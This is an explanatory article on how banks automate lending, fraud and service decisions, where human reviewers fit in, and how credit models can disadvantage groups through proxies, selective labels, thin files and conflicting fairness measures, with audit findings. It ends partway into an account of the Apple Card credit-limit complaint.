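# Bias and unforeseen errors in automated bank decisions, and whether human review catches them

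## How do banks automate decisions, and where does a person review them?

Banks use computer models to make decisions about customers that staff used to make: whether to lend to someone, how much and at what price, whether a payment looks fraudulent, whether to restrict an account, and what to tell a customer who asks for help. The simplest models are sets of if-then rules that managers write. Statistical models estimate a probability from past cases. More recently, banks have added language models, which generate text, and AI agents, which can carry out tasks in other software.

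A model usually gives the bank a recommendation: approve or reject, an amount, a price, or a warning flag. A reviewer, such as a loan officer, underwriter or fraud investigator, can then accept or change it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. Banks rely on reviewers to catch models that disadvantage some groups of customers or fail in ways nobody tested for. Whether this works depends partly on how good reviewers are at spotting mistakes and partly on how many decisions they see.

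### From application to notice

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) traces the consumer loan process in Germany. The applicant first fills in a form online, in a branch or through an adviser. The bank adds what it already knows from the applicant's accounts, such as income, spending and past transactions. It also buys a credit score, usually from Schufa, a credit bureau that collects repayment records from many lenders.

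From these data the bank estimates the probability that the applicant will default. According to BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), a study by the German financial supervisor, the typical technique was logistic regression. It multiplies each characteristic $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

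The bank chooses the weights that best fit its records of past applications and what became of them.

The bank turns a borrower's estimated probability of default, $p$, into a decision by setting a cut-off. Suppose it earns €600 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses €5,400 if the borrower defaults. Its expected profit in euros is $600(1-p) - 5400p$, which falls to zero at $p = 0.10$. A bank that considered only expected profit would reject everyone with an estimated risk above 10%. Real cut-offs also reflect interest rates, legal constraints and how much risk management is willing to take.

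A bank can also use the same estimate to set the loan's price. The expected loss on this loan is €108 at a default risk of 2% and €432 at 8%, so a bank that prices by risk charges the borrower with the higher estimate more. An estimate that is too high therefore causes some applicants to be refused a loan and others to overpay for one.

The last step is notifying the applicant. BaFin found that applicants could get an approval or rejection within minutes, and the money for small loans almost immediately. But consumers often have little idea why a bank decided as it did, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from HIIG, the Berlin research institute where most of the *Crediting Humans* team works. This matters for review because applicants who cannot see what went wrong have little basis for a complaint.

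### Four places for a person

In the strictest arrangement, called human-in-the-loop in the narrow sense, a person approves each output before it takes effect. German banks must work this way for corporate loans above a risk threshold, and staff must document their own assessment. BaFin found no fully automated building loans either. Even when a bank sent an offer online within minutes, employees had to verify the data and the value of the property.

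Under referral, the system decides the clear cases and passes the borderline ones to a person, who may then look at them closely. This costs less than having a person review every case, but the system refers only the cases it scores as uncertain. If it wrongly approves or refuses a case with high confidence, nobody has a reason to review the decision.

In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can step in. The monitor mostly watches totals and alerts, and may never read an individual application. Alternatively, a bank may review a decision only after a customer complains, so the customer has to notice the error.

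Banks tend to describe all of these arrangements as having a human in the loop. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them in 2025. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) charts nine banks' answers on credit scoring. At four, AI supported the decision without making it, one reviewed the AI's decisions manually, one had no human in the loop, and three gave some other answer. For some banks, "human in the loop" meant only that an employee would explain the decision if the customer asked. The ECB's slides describe small retail loans as "sometimes" automated in one place and "often" in another. All of this is self-reported, and *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), the ECB newsletter article on the workshops, cautions against generalising from so small a sample.

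How much the reviewer is allowed to do also matters. HIIG's project page, *Human in the loop*, distinguishes reviewers who can examine a decision in full from those who can only make changes and those bound by fixed criteria. A reviewer who only checks that the payslips are attached cannot correct a bad estimate of default risk. Züger and colleagues add that European limits on purely automated decisions have led some organisations to include people only as a formality.

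### How German lenders divide the work

*Crediting Humans* describes what staff do, which adoption surveys rarely cover. Züger and colleagues held a roundtable with 13 experts, then 13 interviews with 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The study covered consumer loans of up to about €1 million.

In the process they describe, the bank's system displays a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the loan officer sends the application to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system. According to HIIG, front-desk staff don't have this freedom in clear cases. They contribute mainly by helping applicants enter their finances correctly beforehand, since input errors often cause applications to fail.

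Staff can also bypass the lights by taking an unusual case out of the system and processing it manually. The interviews contain two examples. One adviser had assumed that the bank would never give a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a colleague found their situation understandable and told him to do everything by hand. Another described a couple where the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the severance money easily covered the gap, but the form had no place to enter this, so the system recorded him as having no income.

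In both cases the rules would have turned away people who could probably pay, and a conversation saved the application. People who apply through a website have no such conversation. One banker pointed out that online forms have no free-text field, so the bank never sees information that does not fit the boxes.

The study offers less evidence on whether overrides improve lending in general. Züger and colleagues did not compare the process with full automation, and bankers who call their own judgement indispensable have a stake in the answer. The interviews also revealed some confusion about the tool. Managers explained that it ran on fixed rules, while employees who used it every day called it AI. A reviewer who does not know what kind of system produced a red light will struggle to judge when to distrust it.

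### Fraud checks, account restrictions and customer service

In fraud detection, a model scores transactions as they happen and raises alerts, which a fraud investigator follows up. All the banks in the ECB workshops kept some human involvement, but for some systems that meant oversight after the decision, for instance when a client complained. If a bank holds a payment or restricts an account as soon as an alert appears, the customer is affected before anyone reviews the alert.

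In customer service, when a language model drafts an answer for a call-centre worker, the worker can correct it before it reaches the customer. Chatbot answers and automated guidance on how to use an account or product go directly to the customer. A person can read the transcript later, but by then the customer may have acted on it.

### How far automation had gone by 2026

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks use AI. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, put the share at more than 85% for the large banks under European supervision. The EBA also found that 55% of the banks it surveyed used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, most commonly to detect and report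 suspicious activity, assist call-centre staff, guide customers through digital tasks, or run chat and voice assistants.

Far fewer large banks report using AI for credit scoring than for fraud detection. Ten of the banks in the ECB workshops used it for credit scoring, and the ECB said these made up about 67% of the large banks that reported such a system in production. That implies a total of about 15 banks, out of the roughly 110 that supply these data, compared with about 38 for fraud detection by the same calculation. None of the participating banks used generative AI for either purpose.

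These numbers are a poor measure of how many decisions a machine makes alone, because a system can decide alone without counting as AI. The fixed rules behind the German traffic light can reject an applicant as finally as a neural network. BaFin classes logistic regression as machine learning, but Singh and colleagues note that its status under the EU's AI Act is unclear. BaFin had already found in 2023 that some German banks fully automated instalment loans, mostly with no employee involved unless the client was new.

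For agents the best source is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported the results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. The 105 firms that completed the full survey answered detailed questions about agents:

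| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Any agents deployed | 80% |
| Agents that support human decisions | 80% |
| Agents that execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Automated customer communications, in use | 16% |
| Automated customer communications, in use or planned | 34% |

No more than 9% of respondents expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The respondents included insurers and investment firms as well as banks.

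A commercially sponsored survey suggests wider use of AI than the regulators' figures do. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, reported on research by FT Longitude with the software companies SAS and Microsoft, in which 299 of 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions and 76% expected autonomous decisions at scale by 2031. The figures differ partly because "using AI in credit decisions" covers tools that summarise documents as well as tools that reject applicants, and because banks that are cautious in 2026 may still expect to automate more by 2031. SAS and Microsoft also sell these systems, so the regulators' figures are the better guide to current practice.

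### Two kinds of lending error

A lender makes a wrongful approval when it lends to an applicant who then defaults, and a wrongful rejection when it refuses one who would have repaid.

A rejection is "wrongful" here if the applicant would have repaid, and even a sensible policy produces many such errors. If 1,000 applicants really have a default risk of 12%, a bank using the 10% cut-off from the earlier example rejects them all, although 880 would have repaid. Rejecting them still makes financial sense, because the bank would lose an average of €120 per loan. The process fails when the estimate is wrong, or when the bank ignored something it could have found out, like the severance payment.

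A bank discovers a mistaken approval when the borrower stops paying, but it almost never discovers a mistaken rejection, because the applicant borrows elsewhere or gives up and the bank's records show only the refusal. To find these mistakes, it would have to lend to some of the people it would normally refuse and accept the losses.

This lopsided feedback affects reviewers too. When a loan officer overrides a red light, the loan may later default under the officer's name, but overriding a green light leaves no evidence of a mistake. Züger and colleagues heard of a credit department that turned down a customer whose business looked sound because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. Nobody could identify the good loans the bank had missed by doing this. Züger and colleagues also note that a reviewer whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one whose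 bonus depends on the volume of lending.

### Discrimination, single errors and what a reviewer can notice

Some errors harm particular groups more than others. The law forbids lenders to discriminate on protected characteristics such as race, sex or age. American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, which are similar to direct and indirect discrimination in European law. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a bank demands a guarantor from women but not from men with the same finances. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. For example, a rule that counts only an applicant's current salary does not refer to sex, but it excludes parents on leave, most of whom are women. Whether the rule is justified would depend on whether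 the bank could judge these parents' ability to repay about as well in another way, such as by using the salary they will return to.

BaFin found only a few rating procedures that discriminated, for example by gender, and reported that these had since changed. It also observed that income and assets correlate with gender and origin, but that supervisory law requires banks to consider them. The law firm Morrison Foerster says biased algorithms create legal risk for American lenders in fraud detection, customer engagement and pricing, as well as underwriting.

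A biased model can still make many correct decisions, and a reviewer may not notice the wrong ones. Suppose a model overestimates the default risk of one group by two percentage points. If the cut-off is 10%, it rejects members of that group whose true risk is between 8% and 10%. Members with a true risk of 3% still get their loans, perhaps at a higher price. A reviewer who reads the rejected files one at a time sees estimates between 10% and 12%, which look ordinary, and has nothing to compare them with. The bias shows only when someone compares estimates with repayment across many borrowers.

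By contrast, the system's answer was wrong for the couple with the severance payment whether or not it treated any protected group unfairly, and an adviser who talked to them could see why within minutes. If they had applied through a website and received a red light, a reviewer could have seen the error just as easily, but the file would not have been sent to one.

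## How can a model that is never told race or sex still treat groups unequally?

American law bars credit scoring companies from using race, sex, religion or marital status (Albanesi and Vamossy, *Credit Scores*, 2024), and lenders that build their own models also leave out race and sex. A woman and a man with identical files therefore get identical scores. But files differ on average between women and men and between Black and White applicants, and a model can also be less accurate for one group than for another.

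### Proxies

A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected characteristic. The length of someone's credit history is one example. American parents can add a child to their credit card as an authorised user, which gives the child a credit history before they have borrowed anything. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people and found that Black and Hispanic children were half as likely as White children to have an authorised-user account. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Credit Scores and Length of Credit History* (2025), which matched credit records to a survey panel, also found that Black consumers made less use of authorised-user and joint accounts. A model that rewards long histories will therefore tend to favour White applicants, even if it is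 never given anyone's race.

How much harm this does depends on whether the proxy also predicts default. Albanesi and Vamossy compared a widely used credit score with a machine learning model they trained on credit bureau files. According to the industry, the length of a person's credit history explains 15% of the variation in scores. It explained only 8% of the variation in their model's rankings, although the model predicted default better. This suggests that the industry gives length of history too much weight, which disadvantages people with short histories.

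Late payments are a harder case because they also differ by race but are among the best evidence a lender has. When Bakker and colleagues reweighted their data to give Black people the same mix of authorised-user accounts as White people, the gap in average scores shrank by 12% at most. Also matching late payments and delinquencies accounted for a further 65% of the gap. A lender that dropped every variable correlated with race would lose much of what it knows about risk.

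### What flexible models pick up

Logistic regression gives each variable a single weight. Newer methods can also fit thresholds and combinations, such as an income that matters only when the loan is large relative to the value of the house. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013 with both logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Neither model used race. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics site, they report that the random forest gave a lower estimated risk than logistic regression did for about 65% of White and Asian borrowers but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

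They considered two explanations, flexibility and triangulation. An invented example can show the difference. Suppose a bank records whether each applicant's income fell, held steady or jumped over the past year, and the applicants belong to two groups of equal size. Incomes held steady for 80% of group A but only 40% of group B. In both groups, the rest are split evenly between falls and jumps.

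In the first scenario, people with steady incomes have a 4% default risk and everyone else has a 10% risk, whichever group they belong to. A regression with one weight for income change cannot fit a risk that is high whether income falls or rises, so it gives everyone the average of 6.4%. Switching to a flexible model, which gives the correct 4% and 10%, lowers the estimated risk for 80% of group A but only 40% of group B, an effect Fuster and colleagues call flexibility.

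In the second scenario, income changes have no effect on default, and the risk is 4% throughout group A and 10% throughout group B. The regression now predicts 7% for everyone. Three quarters of the people with unsteady incomes belong to group B, so the flexible model predicts 8.5% for them and 6% for people with steady incomes. It uses a permitted variable as a proxy for group membership. A member of group A with an unsteady income is therefore scored at 8.5%, though their true risk is 4%.

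Fuster and colleagues tested which explanation fitted the mortgage data by first adding race to the logistic regression and then switching to the random forest. If the random forest had gained its advantage by triangulating race, adding race to the regression should have produced most of the same improvement. It produced between 2% and 8% of that improvement, depending on the measure of accuracy, so they concluded that flexibility explained most of the effect. However, the test measures accuracy across all borrowers, so triangulation could matter a good deal to a small group while barely changing overall accuracy.

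Fuster and colleagues estimated that machine learning would widen differences in interest rates but make it easier for disadvantaged groups to get a mortgage.

Albanesi and Vamossy later found a more favourable pattern. Their model ranked young, low-income and, in most cases, minority borrowers higher than the conventional score did. Whether a flexible model helps a group depends partly on what the bank used before. Fuster and colleagues replaced a simple model with a complex one on the same mortgage data, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy replaced a commercial score that relied heavily on length of credit history and recent applications for credit.

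### Traces of earlier decisions

If a bank trains a model to predict which applications its loan officers would approve, the model will reproduce the officers' habits, including any prejudice. Most lenders avoid this by predicting repayment instead. But they usually have repayment records only for people someone approved, so past approval decisions still shape the data.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, measured gender bias in staff decisions at an Asian platform that made loans of about $450. The staff had decided 311,200 applications without AI. The researchers fitted a statistical model to these decisions and estimated two kinds of bias, both favouring women. With belief-based bias, evaluators initially assumed men were worse credit risks, but revised that assumption as they saw individual men repay. Preference-based bias was a penalty for men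 that remained regardless of their repayment record.

The platform had also approved every applicant for a month as an experiment, which let Hu and colleagues compare men and women who would really have repaid. They simulated the evaluators' decisions with and without each bias, then trained a machine learning model, XGBoost, on the loans approved in each simulation. The table gives the approval rate of women who would repay minus that of men who would repay, in percentage points.

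| Who decides | Both biases present | Preference bias removed | Belief bias removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 9.69 | 6.94 | 5.14 | 2.48 |
| XGBoost | 7.49 | 6.20 | 7.43 | 5.57 |

The machine learning model had a smaller gap than the biased evaluators whose loans it was trained on. Removing both biases from the training data cut the model's gap by about a quarter, so most of the gap had another source. One possible source is that women on the platform repaid more reliably on average, which affects a model's scores even when the evaluators are fair. With the biases removed, the simulated evaluators did better than the machine learning model. These results depend on the researchers' model of how evaluators think. They also depend on repayment records that the researchers filled in from similar borrowers when a simulated evaluator approved someone the real staff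 had refused.

The missing outcomes, which researchers call selective labels, cause problems even if nobody was prejudiced. On Prosper, an American site where individuals lent to one another, investors funded only 8.3% of the 247,443 loan requests posted between March 2007 and October 2008 (Fu, Huang and Singh, 2020, *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*). A model trained on the funded loans has no repayment data for the other 92% of requests.

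The resulting error can make the model too lenient or too harsh. Suppose loan officers approved people from one neighbourhood only if a local employer vouched for them, but didn't record the reference. These borrowers repaid unusually well, so a model trained on their loans will underestimate the risk of the next applicant from there. If the officers had instead approved hardly anyone from the neighbourhood, the model would extrapolate from people elsewhere and might be too harsh.

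Fu and colleagues trained a model on the funded Prosper loans without giving it gender or race. They still found suggestive evidence of gender and racial bias in the model, under several definitions of fairness, and found bias in the investors' choices too. A statistical correction removed the model's measured bias but made it slightly less accurate. The corrected model still chose better investments than the human lenders had.

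### Predicting the wrong outcome

A bank also has to decide what the model should predict. The common American credit scores estimate the chance that someone will fall 90 days behind on any account within two years. A mortgage lender wants to know whether the person will repay the mortgage, which is a narrower question.

Suppose 3% of each of two groups would default on a mortgage, but 10% of the first group and 20% of the second would fall behind on a credit card. A model that predicts missed payments of any kind will correctly rate the second group as more likely to miss one, but a mortgage lender that uses it will refuse too many people from that group.

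Credit bureau data make this a realistic worry. Among Black 30-year-olds in the data of Bakker and colleagues, the most common overdue debts were phone, electricity and similar bills, followed by medical bills, and 15% were behind on a credit card. Almost none were behind on a mortgage, although few people have one at that age. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that defaults on other loans were closely related to mortgage defaults, so a broader measure of default is still informative. They also pointed out that some lenders do not report missed payments to the credit bureaus, so two people can miss the same payment and only one of them will have it on file.

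### Thin files

A credit file is thin when it covers few loans or few years. Thin files can harm a group even if its members are as reliable as everyone else and the model is correct on average.

Imagine two groups in which half the applicants have a 4% default risk and half have a 16% risk. Applicants in the first group have full files, from which the bank can identify each person's type perfectly, so it gives them scores of 4% and 16%. Applicants in the second group have thin files, which indicate the right type only 75% of the time. Of the people whose thin file looks safe, three quarters really have a 4% risk and one quarter have a 16% risk. Their actual default rate is

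$$0.75 \times 4\% + 0.25 \times 16\% = 7\%.$$

For those whose thin file looks risky, the same calculation gives 13%. A well-built model will assign exactly these scores.

If the bank refuses anyone above 6%, it approves every low-risk applicant with a full file and refuses every low-risk applicant with a thin one. An accuracy check would find no mistake in the scores, since 7% of the people scored at 7% default. If the bank raised the cut-off only slightly, to 8%, it would approve half of each group. To approve applicants with thin files at the original cut-off, it would need better information. If thin files classified applicants correctly 84% of the time instead of 75%, applicants whose thin files looked safe would score just under 6% and get their loans. A reviewer can help by asking for evidence that the credit bureau lacks, such as rent receipts.

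Blattner and Nelson looked for this pattern in the credit reports of 50 million Americans. Rejected mortgage applicants have no mortgage to repay, so the researchers checked whether these applicants fell behind on other debts, such as car loans. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The AUC of a common credit score was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

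Blattner and Nelson then tested whether better modelling would help. Training a separate model for each group or giving minority and low-income applicants more weight in training barely narrowed the difference in precision. Differences in credit files, including sparse records, past defaults and fewer types of loan, explained roughly half of it. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the gap in approval rates by about half. They concluded that better prediction technology could not solve the problem.

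Later work by Albanesi and Vamossy challenges this account. They found that their model improved accuracy most for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled thin files better. Both findings can be partly true, because a model can improve accuracy most for people with thin files and still be less accurate for them than for other borrowers. The result for minority borrowers is less certain than the one for young borrowers, since the data included zip codes but not race.

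Bakker and colleagues question how much thin files explain. By age 30, 94% of Black Americans had a credit file, slightly more than the population as a whole, and they averaged 10 accounts against 11 for White Americans. But by that age, 73% of Black Americans had recently been at least 90 days late on a debt, compared with 36% of White Americans. These figures suggest that filling in thin files would not close much of the racial gap in scores. However, they describe the general population, while Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants and counted past defaults among the features that make a file less informative.

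### Three measures of fairness that conflict

Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. A model is calibrated within a group if its predicted default rates match the actual ones, so that, for example, 7% of the group's members with a score of 7% go on to default. The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the comparison group, so a ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. The gap in wrongful rejections is the difference between groups in the share of good payers (applicants who would have repaid) that the bank refuses.

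The thin-file example passes the first test and fails the other two. At the 6% cut-off, the bank approves 50% of people with full files and nobody with a thin file, so the adverse impact ratio is zero. It refuses 100% of good payers with thin files and 47% of those with full files. The second group includes good payers because most people with a 16% risk would repay.

In principle, better data could satisfy all three measures in that example, because the two groups have the same default rate. If default rates differ, even ideal data will not do it. Suppose everyone has a full file. Group A has 800 applicants with a 4% risk and 200 with a 16% risk, while group B has 400 and 600. The default rates are 6.4% and 11.2%. With a 6% cut-off, the bank approves 80% of group A and wrongly rejects 17.9% of its good payers. It then has three options for group B:

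| Policy for group B | Approval rate | Adverse impact ratio | Good payers refused | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the same 6% cut-off | 40% | 0.50 | 56.8% | 4.0% |
| Match group A's approval rate | 80% | 1.00 | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| Match group A's wrongful rejections | 81% | 1.01 | 17.9% | 10.1% |

The second and third policies require the bank to approve about 400 people from group B who have a 16% risk and refuse everyone in group A with the same risk. The bank could set a different cut-off for each group, which is disparate treatment, or it could keep one cut-off and give those 400 people scores below 6%, but then the scores would no longer be calibrated. The last two rows also differ slightly from each other, so the bank cannot exactly equalise approval rates and wrongful rejections at the same time.

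There is a general proof for scores, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan in 2016. Call the group's default rate $p$, the average score of its future defaulters $d$ and the average score of its good payers $r$. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group must equal the default rate:

$$pd + (1-p)r = p, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r}{1-d}.$$

Suppose the bank also wants balance, meaning that future defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and good payers also have the same average score in both groups. Then $d$ and $r$ are the same for both groups, so the equation gives both groups the same $p$. The only exception is perfect prediction, where $r = 0$, $d = 1$ and the fraction on the right is undefined.

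American credit scores show this conflict. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell seriously behind on a debt within four years, according to Bakker and colleagues. By the standard of calibration, the scores were too generous to Black borrowers. An earlier version of the paper, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), found that among people who had no such delinquency over the following four years, Black people's scores were on average 71 points lower than White people's. By the standard of balance, the scores were too harsh on Black borrowers. The gap was about 13 points among people who made no late payments between 1997 and 2020.

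### Why leaving out race or sex can worsen calibration

A model that ignores group membership gives the same score to everyone with the same file. If the file predicts default imperfectly, people with that file may default at different rates in different groups.

If everyone in groups A and B from the table has a thin file that is right 75% of the time, a safe-looking file is more likely to be right in group A, where a larger share of applicants are safe. Among people with safe-looking files, 4.9% default in A and 8% in B. A model without data on group membership scores both at 6.2%, which is too high for A and too low for B. If the bank added that data, the model could give the correct 4.9% and 8%.

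Correct scores would not necessarily help the disadvantaged group. With a cut-off of 7%, the model that ignores the group approves everyone with a safe-looking file. The calibrated model refuses everyone in group B with such a file, including the two thirds whose true risk is 4%. Bakker and colleagues estimate that adding the predictive information in race to American credit scores would widen the average gap between Black and White people from 100 points to about 130.

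Leaving race or sex out of a model harms some groups. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) reconstructed an online lender's risk model and found that it underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. Adding race and sex corrected both errors, but American law prohibits lenders from doing this because it counts as disparate treatment.

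## What have audits of automated lending found?

An auditor can usually find out which applicants a lender approved and what it charged them. It is much harder to tell whether a gap between two groups comes from a real difference in risk or from a mistake in the model. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination, which public debate often confuses. A disparity does not prove discrimination, because calling something discrimination also takes a judgement about context and fairness.

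### What counts as evidence of bias

The most common audit compares approval rates or interest rates between groups, usually as an adverse impact ratio. The comparison needs little data, but a perfectly accurate model can produce a ratio well below 1. In the earlier example of groups A and B with full credit files, the ratio was 0.50 only because more members of group B were likely to default.

Auditors often test for discrimination with a regression, which compares applicants who have the same income, credit score and so on. If they lack some of the lender's data, they may mistake a difference in risk for discrimination, or miss discrimination that is there. This is a serious problem with online lenders, whose models can use thousands of variables. Even with all the data, a regression can miss discrimination. Suppose a model overcharges everyone with a short credit history, and women have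 shorter histories on average. Women then pay too much on average, but a regression that controls for length of history shows no effect of sex, because a woman and a man with equally long histories pay the same price.

Default rates show who repaid, but comparing them between groups can mislead an auditor. A group held to a stricter standard should default less often, yet default rates can also differ when the standard is the same. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's risk of default exactly and approves everyone below 10%. In group A, 800 borrowers have a 2% risk and 200 have an 8% risk, so 3.2% default. In group B, 200 have a 2% risk, 400 have a 6% risk and 400 have an 8% risk, so 6% default. An auditor might conclude that the lender was lenient with group B, although it used the same cut-off for everyone.

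If the lender then starts refusing members of group B with an 8% risk, while still lending to members of group A with the same risk, group B's default rate falls to 4.7%. That is still higher than group A's, so the auditor would conclude that the lender is lenient towards group B even though it now discriminates against them. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. An average default rate includes many borrowers who were never close to the cut-off, but only the default rates of borrowers near the cut-off indicate where the lender set it.

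Coots and colleagues compare profits instead, an idea they credit to the economist Gary Becker. When a lender prices by risk, interest from the people who repay covers the losses on those who don't. Suppose it lends €1,000 for a year, loses everything if the borrower defaults and wants an average return of 8%. For a borrower with default risk $p$, it needs an interest rate $r$ such that

$$(1-p)(1+r) = 1.08.$$

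To earn 8% on average, the lender charges 10.2% interest to a borrower with a 2% risk of default and 17.4% to one with an 8% risk. Two groups can therefore have different default rates and be equally profitable. But if the model estimates a group's risk at 8% when it is 6%, the group pays 17.4% instead of 14.9%, and the lender earns 10.3% on its loans. An unusually high return on one group's loans suggests that the lender overcharged that group.

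### Prices that did not match the risk

Coots and colleagues applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform approved and priced loans without human involvement, so no reviewer could have caused or corrected the gaps. The researchers pooled each group's loans and calculated the annual return, which depends on both how much borrowers paid and when.

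| Borrowers | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Relative to risk, the platform's prices favoured men and Black borrowers, which a comparison of interest rates alone would miss. Women paid about the same rate as men but defaulted less often, so their loans were more profitable. Black borrowers paid more than White borrowers, but they paid almost the same rate as Hispanic borrowers and defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers did. The gaps were modest. On a $9,400 loan, a difference of 0.8 percentage points is worth about $75 in the first year, and less as the borrower pays off the loan.

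Mispricing seems to explain this better than differences in risk do. Lenders may seek a higher return on riskier loans, as this platform did. Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so their loans should have earned slightly more than the others, but they earned less.

Another possibility is that Black borrowers and men shopped around more and accepted only cheap offers. To check this, Coots and colleagues used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for. The same gaps appeared. The estimate is rough because they had to assume that people who turned down an offer would have repaid like similar people who accepted one.

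A lender could also create such gaps by charging customers more when they seem willing to pay it. Coots and colleagues argue that an audit should still flag this practice, because American courts have rejected "market forces" as a justification for unequal loan terms.

They trace the gaps at least partly to the miscalibration described earlier, in which risk estimates were too low for Black borrowers and slightly too high for women. The platform withheld its risk score, so they found these errors in a substitute model that they trained on the same variables. The platform's model might not make the same errors, so they also looked at the interest rates it charged, which should rise with its risk score. Among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men, as one would expect if the platform's model did make those errors.

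Adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected the errors but hardly changed its overall accuracy (the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667), so a bank that monitored only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. Under the corrected model, the platform's approval rate would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women. Black borrowers' average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points.

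The audit has weaknesses. American lenders are not allowed to collect data on race or sex except for mortgages, so the platform inferred race from surnames and places of residence, and sex from first names. Someone with a 70% probability of being Black is given a weight of 0.7 in the averages for Black borrowers. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, so the true gaps may be larger than the measured ones. The audit also covers only people who got a loan, so a lender that turned away minority applicants at random and charged the rest fairly would pass.

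Coots and colleagues think their findings probably extend to other lenders. They cite studies that found similar errors in consumer credit scores, including one in which the scores overestimated risk for women with subprime loans.

### Approval gaps and the cost of closing them

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several models' approval decisions on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a one-year default rate of 15.2%. The data did not include ethnicity, so Alcarva used surnames and postcode clusters to identify a disadvantaged group.

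Under logistic regression, the disadvantaged group's approval rate was 0.67 times that of other applicants. Ratios below 0.80 are a common warning sign of disparate impact. Among good payers, the group's approval rate under this model was 16.5 percentage points lower. A neural network predicted default better, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but its approval ratio was 0.58. Differences between women and men were small.

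Alcarva then tried three ways to narrow the gap:

- Reweighing changes how much each past case counts in training, to even out default rates between the groups in the training data.
- Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess an applicant's group from the first model's internal calculations, and penalises the first model when the guesses are good.
- Reject-option adjustment leaves the model alone but changes some decisions close to the cut-off.

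Alcarva applied adversarial debiasing to a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees.

| Model | Correction | Adverse impact ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.67 | 0.734 |
| Logistic regression | Reweighing | 0.85 | 0.723 |
| Neural network | None | 0.58 | 0.792 |
| Gradient boosting | Adversarial debiasing | 0.84 | 0.765 |

Reject-option adjustment raised the neural network's ratio to 0.81 without retraining. The corrected gradient-boosting model was more accurate than the uncorrected logistic regression and had a smaller approval gap, so a bank replacing an old model might be able to improve both.

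But the exact figures are hard to trust. Alcarva reports that logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group 5.7 percentage points less often than others. If the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.67, the rates must be about 12% and 17%. If 85% of applicants would repay, a model that approved so few could be right at most about a third of the time, but Alcarva reports an accuracy of 78.5%. He also writes that the models did not use group membership, yet lists a weight for it among the logistic regression's coefficients.

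Even if the figures are right, a small fall in AUC does not show how many more borrowers would default after the correction or how much money the lender would lose, and either could be large. In the United States, reject-option adjustment would also normally count as disparate treatment, because it depends on the applicant's group.

### What two American investigations found

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, used a statistical model in its credit decisions, and a customer service agent could not explain the difference.

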